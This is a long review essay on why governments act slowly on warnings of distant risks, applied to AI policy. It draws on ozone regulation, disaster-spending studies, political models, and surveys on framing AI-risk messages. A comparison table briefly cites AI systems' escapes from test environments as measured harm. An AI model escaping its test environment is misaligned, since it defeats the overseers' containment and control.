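Benegal and Scruggs's later review, *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, found the same pattern in recessions since the 1970s, but people's own income and employment mattered much less than the state of the economy. The pattern may therefore have another explanation, because politicians and newspapers also change what they talk about in a recession. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz tested this in 2017 with surveys of the same Americans before and after the financial crisis. They found little sign that worsening economic conditions had reduced people's concern, and thought signals from political leaders were a better explanation. Their study deserves more weight than a comparison of different people in different years, because it could show whose opinions had changed.

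Some psychologists have proposed a broader theory, the "finite pool of worry", in which concern about one danger leaves less for others. The Covid-19 pandemic was a good test of it. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. The participants considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid. Matthew Sisco and colleagues later studied China, Italy and the United States. They too found no finite pool of worry, but they found signs of a finite pool of attention, as people talked less about climate change while they were talking about the pandemic.

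A minister may therefore stay just as worried about a distant risk during a crisis but have no time for it. However, these studies were of the public, and ministers are probably busier than voters.

They also concern the whole economy, while Born, Rajan and Joy each criticised the industry that was booming. A general recession could make voters less interested in AI risk, whereas a collapse of AI companies alone could make the industry's promises less convincing.

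### Ozone protection under a deregulating government

Policymakers sometimes act on warnings even when the economy is booming and political confidence is high. In 1987, after almost five years of economic growth and under a president who wanted less regulation, the United States led the way to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricted a profitable group of ozone-depleting chemicals.

The warning began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions leave it unchanged. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

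Manufacturers called the theory unproven and paid for their own research. But DuPont, the largest producer, publicly promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, which had cheap alternatives, and in 1978 the government banned most of them.

Then progress stalled. Ronald Reagan's first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was sceptical, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. The US National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent by 1984.

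In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. The finding frightened the public, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the treaty talks relied on the older theory instead.

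In 1986 the main American industry group dropped its opposition to international limits on CFCs, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Environmental groups were suing to force the EPA to act, so the companies risked strict rules at home that their European competitors would escape, whereas a treaty would bind them all. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue.

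Reagan's officials still disagreed. Newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred to encourage people to wear hats and sunglasses, which brought him widespread ridicule. But the president's economic advisers calculated that the benefits of a treaty would greatly exceed the costs. The EPA put the cost to the United States at $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. If the United States cut CFCs alone, the benefit would still be about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Even if that estimate was 50 times too high, the country would gain without relying on others to make cuts.

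In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It limited trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries more time and provided for regular reviews of the science. The following March, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to phase them out.

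### What AI has in common with ozone

AI shares some, but not all, of the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol possible. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic urged companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Like DuPont, they may prefer rules that also bind their competitors.

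| Condition | CFCs in 1987 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few large chemical companies | A few companies build the most powerful systems |
| Industry's position | Main US group accepted international limits | Some leaders want to slow down, while others in the industry fight new rules |
| Importance to producers | About 2 percent of DuPont's revenue | The main business of OpenAI and Anthropic |
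| Substitute | Expected within about five years | None that offers the same benefits |
| Measured harm | Large ozone loss over Antarctica | Escapes from test environments, but no global catastrophe |
| Acting alone | Worthwhile for the United States by its own estimate | Could help competitors, and nobody has a comparable estimate |

The last condition probably matters most. An American official in 1987 could support limits on CFCs without knowing what the Soviet Union would do. But an official who thinks the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the others sees a slowdown at home as dangerous unless China slows down too. Advocates could weaken this objection by proposing measures that are worthwhile even if only one country adopts them, such as better security at AI companies.

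The lack of a substitute for AI is less of an obstacle to safety rules than to a ban. Governments could get rid of CFCs because refrigerators could work without them, but governments don't need a replacement for AI to require companies to test it.

### From Bletchley to the race with China

For a short time after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments seemed willing to treat AI like a dangerous chemical. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute.

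The political mood had changed well before the next American president took office. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the fight over the bill had left an organised and well-funded opposition. Critics had begun to call supporters of regulation "decels", meaning people who want to decelerate technology, and Leicht expected the label to hurt them in Europe, where people were worried about competitiveness.

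Leicht thought advocates had contributed to the problem. Rules against future dangers impose costs immediately and bring no visible benefit for years. Some advocates had also stressed that AI might help people design pathogens, and they lost credibility when early evidence suggested that the risk from existing models was limited. He acknowledged that his advice to wait would be less persuasive if AI became dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents first.

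On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, and in December Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state laws on AI.

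Economic growth gave the government another reason to protect the AI industry. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard University, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's contribution, because it includes non-AI computing and because much of the equipment was imported. But a president who wanted credit for growth had little reason to discourage the companies spending the money.

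The boom can't explain the whole change. A new party had taken power in Washington, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones. Britain's Labour government also began to talk more about growth and security, although Leicht had found that it mostly kept its predecessor's commitments on safety. The industry's allies didn't always win, either. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

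A government can take some precautions while publicly dismissing the people who ask for them. In September 2026, Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, were still using the language of a race to reject emergency action after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Yet a month earlier, Trump's administration had introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models.

### Campaign money

Technology investors also began to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

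Campaign spending against politicians who support safety bills can also influence politicians who never face it. Suppose a legislator thinks that supporting a safety bill carries a 10 percent chance of attracting a $2 million campaign against her. She may decide to work on something else, and because the money is then never spent, the public won't see its influence.

But the industry was divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. After the midterm elections that November, the publication Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety had done well. It also found that AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local contests, so the results are only weak evidence that voters punished the industry's candidates for their views on AI.

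### The fall in AI shares

AI companies' share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. If the boom had been protecting the industry from criticism, warnings should have become more persuasive after the fall.

There is very little evidence on whether economic booms help or hinder warnings. Coxon resigned on September 8 and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown four days later, so Congress was already alarmed while share prices were still rising towards their October peak. Share prices had their worst day two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Reuters reported that investors feared the result would slow the construction of data centres. The fall in prices may therefore have been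 a result of political change rather than a cause of it. The Bank of England warned about AI that November, but it was concerned about debt and overpriced shares, not about losing control of the technology.

A longer slump could make officials either more or less likely to act on warnings. Companies with less money might build more slowly and have less to spend on campaigns. But they might also cut safety research first, and a government worried about pensions and jobs might be even less willing to burden them with new rules.

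## What officials gain and lose by acting early

Officials who believe a warning may still wait, because they can lose their jobs for acting early. Voters notice a new tax and companies notice a new rule straight away, but if the precaution works, nobody can be sure that it prevented anything. Elections also come more often than most disasters. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, it has a 33 percent chance of happening within 20 years, but only a 4 percent chance of happening during a two-year term in the US House of Representatives. A member who votes to fund 20 years of protection is blamed for the whole cost, while most of the benefit comes after her term.

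### How American voters respond to disaster spending

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra tested whether American voters reward presidents for preventing disasters. They matched the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,000 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief was money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness was money spent beforehand, for example on flood control. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a county that always voted Republican or always flooded could not distort the result, and they adjusted for national swings in each election.

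When disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, even for projects that started and finished within one presidential term, when the president could most easily have claimed the credit.

Voters were apparently ignoring a very good investment. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next election cycle by an estimated $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including benefits in later years, Healy and Malhotra put the return at about $15. Both estimates are rough. The margin of error on the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13, though even $1.60 would more than repay the cost. The next project might also be less useful than the ones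 the government had already chosen.

Federal spending was in line with what voters rewarded: from 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency said the emphasis on relief was growing partly because critics of the agency's response to events such as Hurricane Andrew had focused on its failures to help victims.

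Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore care more about whether help reaches them personally than about whether it comes before or after a disaster. This is discouraging for people who warn about distant risks, because protection against a pandemic or a dangerous AI system is nearly always shared.

### Whether voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it

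Later studies of real elections mostly find that preparation wins officials few votes. In French municipalities between 2008 and 2020, mayors who had adopted plans to prevent natural disasters gained nothing from them at the polls. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) describes a partial exception in Brazil, where voters rewarded the president's party after droughts for spending on both relief and preparedness, though relief had the larger and more reliable effect.

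Voters also don't consistently punish officials when a disaster strikes. The French mayors became less likely to win re-election. But Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, found that US mayors gained more than 6 percentage points if a disaster struck in the same quarter as the election, perhaps because people rally round their leader. Earlier disasters made no difference. If that is right, a mayor who quietly prevents a flood just before an election may do worse than one who is seen helping flood victims.

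The main challenge to this pessimistic view of voters comes from surveys. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that low electoral rewards don't show that voters dislike prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Participants also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

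People often endorse sensible policies in surveys but vote for other reasons, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. They found 11 disaster-prevention proposals that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all proposals that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster. Voters in a referendum can also see what they are paying for, whereas in an ordinary election they may never hear that the president strengthened a levee.

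Both sets of evidence make sense if voters approve of prevention but rarely notice it. Hartmann adds that they may doubt it will work. He asked people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates with different disaster policies. They gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparation efforts, but when they learned that the preparation had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Similarly, Bechtel and Mannino found in *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021) that information about costs and effectiveness changed Americans' support for preparedness. Having lived through a disaster did not predict support.

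Politicians may therefore be more timid than they need to be. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. Short, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention.

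That advice is reasonable for floods and pandemics, but officials should be slower to apply it to AI. People know what a flood is and roughly what a flood wall does. Americans also ranked extinction low among political issues in Coleman and colleagues' survey.

### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Voters could also punish prevention without being short-sighted or badly informed about politics. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows this with a model in which politicians have private information about their own motives. Hartmann explains that the politicians also know more than voters about how likely a disaster is, and that some are corrupt and profit from prevention spending. A new flood wall could therefore mean that the danger is real or that the mayor is profiting from its construction.

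Suppose 80 percent of politicians are honest and 20 percent are corrupt, and a town needs a new flood wall in 30 percent of mayoral terms. Honest mayors build only when the town needs a wall, and corrupt mayors always build. Out of 100 mayors, 24 honest ones and 20 corrupt ones will build. Voters who see a wall going up should conclude there is a 55 percent chance (24/44) that their mayor is honest. An unknown challenger has an 80 percent chance of being honest, so it makes sense to replace the mayor. If the mayor builds nothing, she must be honest, and voters should keep her.

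Mayors can predict that voters will distrust them for building a wall. If they value re-election enough, honest mayors won't build even when the town needs a wall, and corrupt mayors won't build because they don't want to reveal that they are corrupt. Every mayor then wins re-election, and the town never gets a wall. Suppose a necessary wall costs $10 million and would prevent an average of $50 million in damage. Going without it loses the town an average of $40 million, and if a wall is needed in 30 percent of terms, the average loss is $12 million per term. Voters may know that they are losing money, but they still have reason to distrust any mayor who builds.

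This explains how underspending and high re-election rates can go together, but there is little sign that fear of corruption is the usual cause. The Americans whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed did not consider it an especially good reason to prefer relief, and Hartmann found no evidence that it explained people's doubts in Malawi. A milder suspicion seems more likely for AI, where voters who can't judge a safety rule might think its sponsor is protecting a large company from smaller competitors.

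Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, leave out corruption and consider a politician who could lose office either way. If she does nothing and the disaster happens, she loses. If she acts, she loses only if voters discover that there was no danger. Let p be the chance of disaster without action, and y the chance that, after she acts, nobody ever learns whether she needed to. Doing nothing costs her the election with probability p, and acting costs her the election with probability (1 − p)(1 − y). She will therefore act if

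p > (1 − y)/(2 − y)

In this model, if voters always learn whether a precaution was necessary, the politician acts only when disaster is more likely than not. If there is an 80 percent chance that they won't find out, she acts when the chance of disaster is above 17 percent. The uncertainty makes her more willing to act because voters give her the benefit of the doubt.

For a distant risk, however, the official cares about the chance of disaster before the next election. If that is 2 percent, she will act only if there is about a 98 percent chance that nobody can show the precaution was unnecessary. Voters are prone to outcome bias and may well treat one term without a disaster as proof that a long-term danger was imaginary, even though it does not prove this.

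More sophisticated voters can make matters worse. Fishman and Klunover also consider voters who judge from a decision whether the politician is competent, meaning better informed than they are about the danger. Suppose incompetent politicians always act, to be safe, and competent ones act only when the danger is high. Acting then suggests incompetence, so no politician who wants to keep her job will act. If incompetent politicians never act, inaction suggests incompetence instead, so every politician who wants to keep her job will act. The only stable outcomes are that every politician acts or that none does, and in both cases the competent ones ignore what they know.

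### What officials say about catastrophic risk

Nathan and Hyams asked people in and around government what stops them from dealing with catastrophic risks. They held 16 interviews between late 2019 and 2020, so Covid-19 arrived partway through. They grouped the answers into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside government.

Some sceptics believed that only a disaster would improve current safeguards. In late 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic began, a senior government adviser pointed out that the United States had rethought its domestic security only after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The adviser feared that the world would likewise prepare for pandemics only after one had happened.

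Interviewees described incentives that make it hard to plan ahead. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding, partly because people see each emergency as a freak event. An international civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to their member states, the news and rival agencies competing for budgets, and have little incentive to look for risks.

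Still, many interviewees thought that one person could have some influence. One had convinced a senior aide to a member of Congress that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The member didn't care about the subject, but the aide helped change a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to related ethics research. This suggests that advocates do not always need to persuade the politician.

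Others put more hope in scientists, companies and research funders than in governments. These groups can set professional standards and funding conditions without waiting for an election. But one non-profit director warned that strict rules in one country might drive businesses to another.

The interviews also show that catastrophe can be awkward to discuss at work. One person said that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, and that officials who handle more ordinary risks would find it "too far out". Another, who had left the civil service for a non-profit, hoped that within a few years they could mention existential risk to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Officials with practical jobs tended to move quickly from the threat itself to small improvements in existing programmes. This helps when a small improvement is enough, but it can keep people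 from asking whether the whole programme is too weak.

Sixteen people are far too few to show what most officials think, as Nathan and Hyams acknowledge, so the interviews are better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how common they are. The researchers found participants through trusted contacts and referrals, which got them access to senior people but may have favoured those already interested in the subject. The group included people from companies and campaigning organisations, and not everyone worked directly on catastrophic risk. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit, so an official who raises extreme risks from AI today probably sounds less eccentric.

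### Scattered authority and scarce time

Even a brave official needs time and authority to act. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. A member of the US House may employ at most 18 permanent staff, who handle every subject from farm subsidies to veterans' hospitals as well as requests from constituents. Nathan and Hyams suspect that catastrophic risk is often neglected almost by accident. In such cases, a few extra specialists might do more good than a change in public opinion.

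Authority is a harder problem in Congress because each committee may handle bills only on the subjects in its jurisdiction. AI falls under many committees, with different ones handling military uses, chip exports, consumer protection and research funding. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

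Divided jurisdiction gives more people a chance to stop a bill. If a bill needs approval from four committees and has a 70 percent chance in each, it has only a 24 percent chance of getting through all four. Divided jurisdiction also weakens the incentive to become an expert, since a chair who spends months on AI may control only a small part of the result. A proposed select committee on AI would at least give Congress one place to discuss the whole subject. But divided jurisdiction also helps advocates, because they can try another chair if the first won't listen.

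### Jack Clark on extreme outcomes from AI

*Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (Noosphere89, 2025) reproduces an argument by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about how the most extreme warnings about AI sound to someone in government. Clark thinks many people who go into AI policy are motivated by a literal fear of the end of the world, and that they often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound".

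He imagines a senior policymaker who already has to worry about a land war in Europe, rising prices, a possible conflict between the United States and China, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years and kill everyone unless she makes it her priority. The companies building it are largely outside her control, and the people who understand it can't tell her how likely disaster is.

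Suppose an official does everything an advocate asks. Most of the public never knew about the danger, and most of those who did never believed in it. The official will be known for having acted, but nobody will be able to say whether it was the right thing to do. When the official asks the experts for reassurance, they say these steps were the minimum needed to buy time for the harder problems.

Officials also act to win the approval of people they respect, a motive the voting studies miss. Advocates who call every measure inadequate withhold that approval. They may be right, but they could also say clearly what a measure achieved and thank the person who got it passed.

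Clark's account illustrates how such meetings can go badly but doesn't show how often they do, and he works for a company with a large stake in AI policy. His account also describes 2025, and Congress's reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 suggests that claiming AI could kill everyone no longer ends the conversation as quickly as it might have then. It is still hard for officials to get credit for preventing a disaster.

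### Whether a greater danger makes people less patient

An economic model from 2025 suggests that officials and voters invest less in safety as the danger of extinction grows. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, who will enjoy the benefits of an investment after the parents die. But extinction would leave nobody to benefit, so a higher risk of it makes the future count for less. People then become less willing to make sacrifices for the future, including ones that would make extinction less likely.

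The same cut in the annual risk of extinction adds much less to humanity's expected future when the risk is high. If the risk is 0.2 percent a year, humanity can expect to last about 500 more years, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would double that to 1,000. If the risk is 2 percent a year, humanity can expect only about 50 years, and the same cut would add less than three.

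The result depends on the danger continuing year after year. If humanity instead faced a single dangerous period and was safe afterward, a greater danger would be a stronger reason to act. Removing a 10 percent risk during that period would save ten times as much of the expected future as removing a 1 percent risk. Many people who warn about AI believe that the coming decades are such a period. An official who expects one new threat after another has less reason to believe this.

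Probably few officials reason this way. Most of the benefit of preventing a disaster in the next ten years would go to people alive now, and an official can care about them without thinking about distant descendants. Short terms in office and busy schedules are simpler explanations for delay in government, though the model may help explain fatalism among people who think disaster is nearly inevitable.

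### When governments accept costs for later gains

Elected governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades away. The political scientist Alan Jacobs studied such decisions in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), using the history of public pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions are a good test because a government can either pay today's pensioners from today's taxes or charge workers more now to build a fund for later. In the late 1990s Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions to the national pension plan from less than 6 percent of covered earnings to 9.9 percent within a few years, and to invest the surplus.

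Jacobs argued that politicians make this kind of investment only under three conditions. They must feel safe enough from defeat at the next election to risk annoying voters. They must expect the policy's long-run benefits to society to exceed its costs. And they must have the institutional capacity to get it past organised groups that would rather make somebody else pay. Even a government with a huge majority will therefore not invest in a policy it expects to fail.

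The pension cases are evidence that democracies can make long-term policy, but pensions are easier to act on than most distant risks. Everyone who will retire in 40 years is already alive, so officials can estimate the future bill. Workers also expect to receive a pension themselves, whereas nobody receives a payment when a catastrophe is prevented.

For AI, the expected benefit is probably the hardest of Jacobs's conditions to meet, because experts disagree so widely about the danger. Institutional capacity is also doubtful in the United States, where committees share authority and parts of the industry fight new rules. Electoral safety may have improved a little because the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 midterms. Advocates who can't settle the argument about extinction may do better by proposing measures that also reduce more familiar losses. For instance, an official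 deciding whether to pay for stronger defences against AI-assisted hacking can start from what cyberattacks already cost.

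## Which wording and arguments move listeners

Advocates who fear that people could lose control of AI can lead with extinction or with a more familiar harm, such as job losses. Researchers call this choice framing. In tests on the public, extinction has been the least effective theme, but hardly anyone has tested whether officials react the same way.

### A test of 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

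Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk came last, and most demographic groups ranked them worst or second-worst, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked them fourth.

Because participants had to choose between messages, they could not rate every one highly. But their choices show only how the messages compare, not whether any of them would make people act. Each theme also had only three messages, and mental health did badly largely because of one, in which an AI therapist made a user doubt what was real. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns to raise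 public concern about AI, so they have some interest in finding that such campaigns can work.

A British experiment supports the result on extinction but not the one on jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, reported on 3,467 British adults who had read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, texts about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured some behaviour as well as opinions. Social Change Lab also meant its findings to help campaigners. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects, promised evidence that AI safety advocates could use immediately.

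### Three possible barriers

Trippenbach and his co-authors offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own death defend the beliefs they already hold and push the reminder away.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** Suppose a system's abilities double every year. Someone who sees them go from 1 to 2 in the first year and expects the same increase each year will predict 11 after ten years. The true figure is 1,024. Warnings that AI will soon improve itself very quickly may therefore sound absurd.
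- **Lack of personal connection.** People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nothing in anyone's life resembles an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these ideas from other fields and have no direct evidence that they explain reactions to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced the public. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract to its viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the bombing of their own cities. That may answer the objection to the third explanation, but the film still weakens the first, because people watched it even though it was full of death.

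The third explanation also has problems. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a survey in which 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves than about society. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. People can evidently worry about harms they don't expect to suffer themselves.

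A simpler explanation is that people consider extinction from AI unlikely, or don't see what they could do about it. A resident who opposes a local data centre knows which council to write to and may well win. In February 2026 the campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to a London march, its largest protest so far, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing is easier than marching, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the petitioners also had a much clearer goal.

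A short message may also be a poor test of an argument that takes an hour to explain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate was a 70 percent chance that unrestrained AI development would cause extinction or something similarly severe. But people who attend such a talk are not typical of the public, and many were probably worried before they arrived.

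### The reported fall in concern about losing control

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. One advocate of leading with near-term harms has cited the survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. If true, this would suggest that years of extinction warnings had backfired.

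Advocates should not repeat the figure for a two-year fall in concern, because the Seismic Foundation's own statements don't support it. The announcement of its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) does not include a fall in concern among the main findings. It reports that 60 percent worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57 percent about mass unemployment, and that people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, among others, as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 percent. A survey from a single month also can't show a two-year decline unless someone compares it with an earlier one that asked the same question.

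Small differences in how pollsters count answers can make public concern seem to fall. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* asked 1,509 Americans in the summer of 2025 how concerned they were about that loss. About 31 percent were extremely concerned, 27 percent very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. A headline could give the level of concern as 31, 58 or 85 percent. If one pollster counts all three answers and a later one counts only the strongest, concern will seem to have fallen from 85 to 31 percent even if nobody has changed their mind.

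Surveys show that Americans have become more worried about AI in general. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* found more worry among American adults in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. According to TechSpot (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. Both surveys asked about AI as a whole, so they don't show whether worry about losing control of it has also grown.

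### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Critics have complained that extinction warnings distract from harm that AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the editors of *Nature* called in 2023 for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated several possible effects of AI.

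Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms (by 0.18 points). All groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

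The second experiment gave the critics some support. Extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce the result. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people stop worrying about the other.

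But the experiments measured only what individuals think. Institutions may respond differently, because a committee with time for one hearing on AI has to choose one subject, even though a voter can worry about two at once.

### Personalised stories about the future

A warning may also be more persuasive if listeners can imagine themselves in the situation. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story imagining their own lives after an event they have never experienced. Users describe their circumstances, and the system drafts an opening and suggests phrases as they continue.

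They tested the system on two subjects. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, some used it to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894 people, some used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily routine. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert's story on the same general subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much further the personalised stories moved people, in standard deviations.

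| Effect of the personalised story | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the issue felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellites: how close the issue felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories reduced psychological distance by almost the same amount in both experiments, but they changed people's policy views much more for satellites. The satellite effect of 0.54 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 71st, while the other experiment's effect of 0.16 would move them only to about the 56th. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellite security because it is a less divisive subject. They also asked more detailed policy questions in the second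 experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

Neither subject was AI risk. Money and party politics already shape the argument over AI safety, so the weaker result for science funding may be the better guide for AI risk. Extinction would also be harder to turn into a personal story because nobody could describe life after it, though a speaker could describe the months before.

A story can also make an imaginary danger feel close. Anyone using one as a warning would need to tell listeners how likely the event is, because they can't judge that from the story.

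### The dispute over leading with extinction

Some advocates who want to lead with near-term harms also take the risk of extinction seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues want rules to prevent it, but they argue that politicians will resist a powerful industry only if voters care, and that voters care about jobs and children. Public anger about a specific harm could then lead to rules with wider uses, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers.

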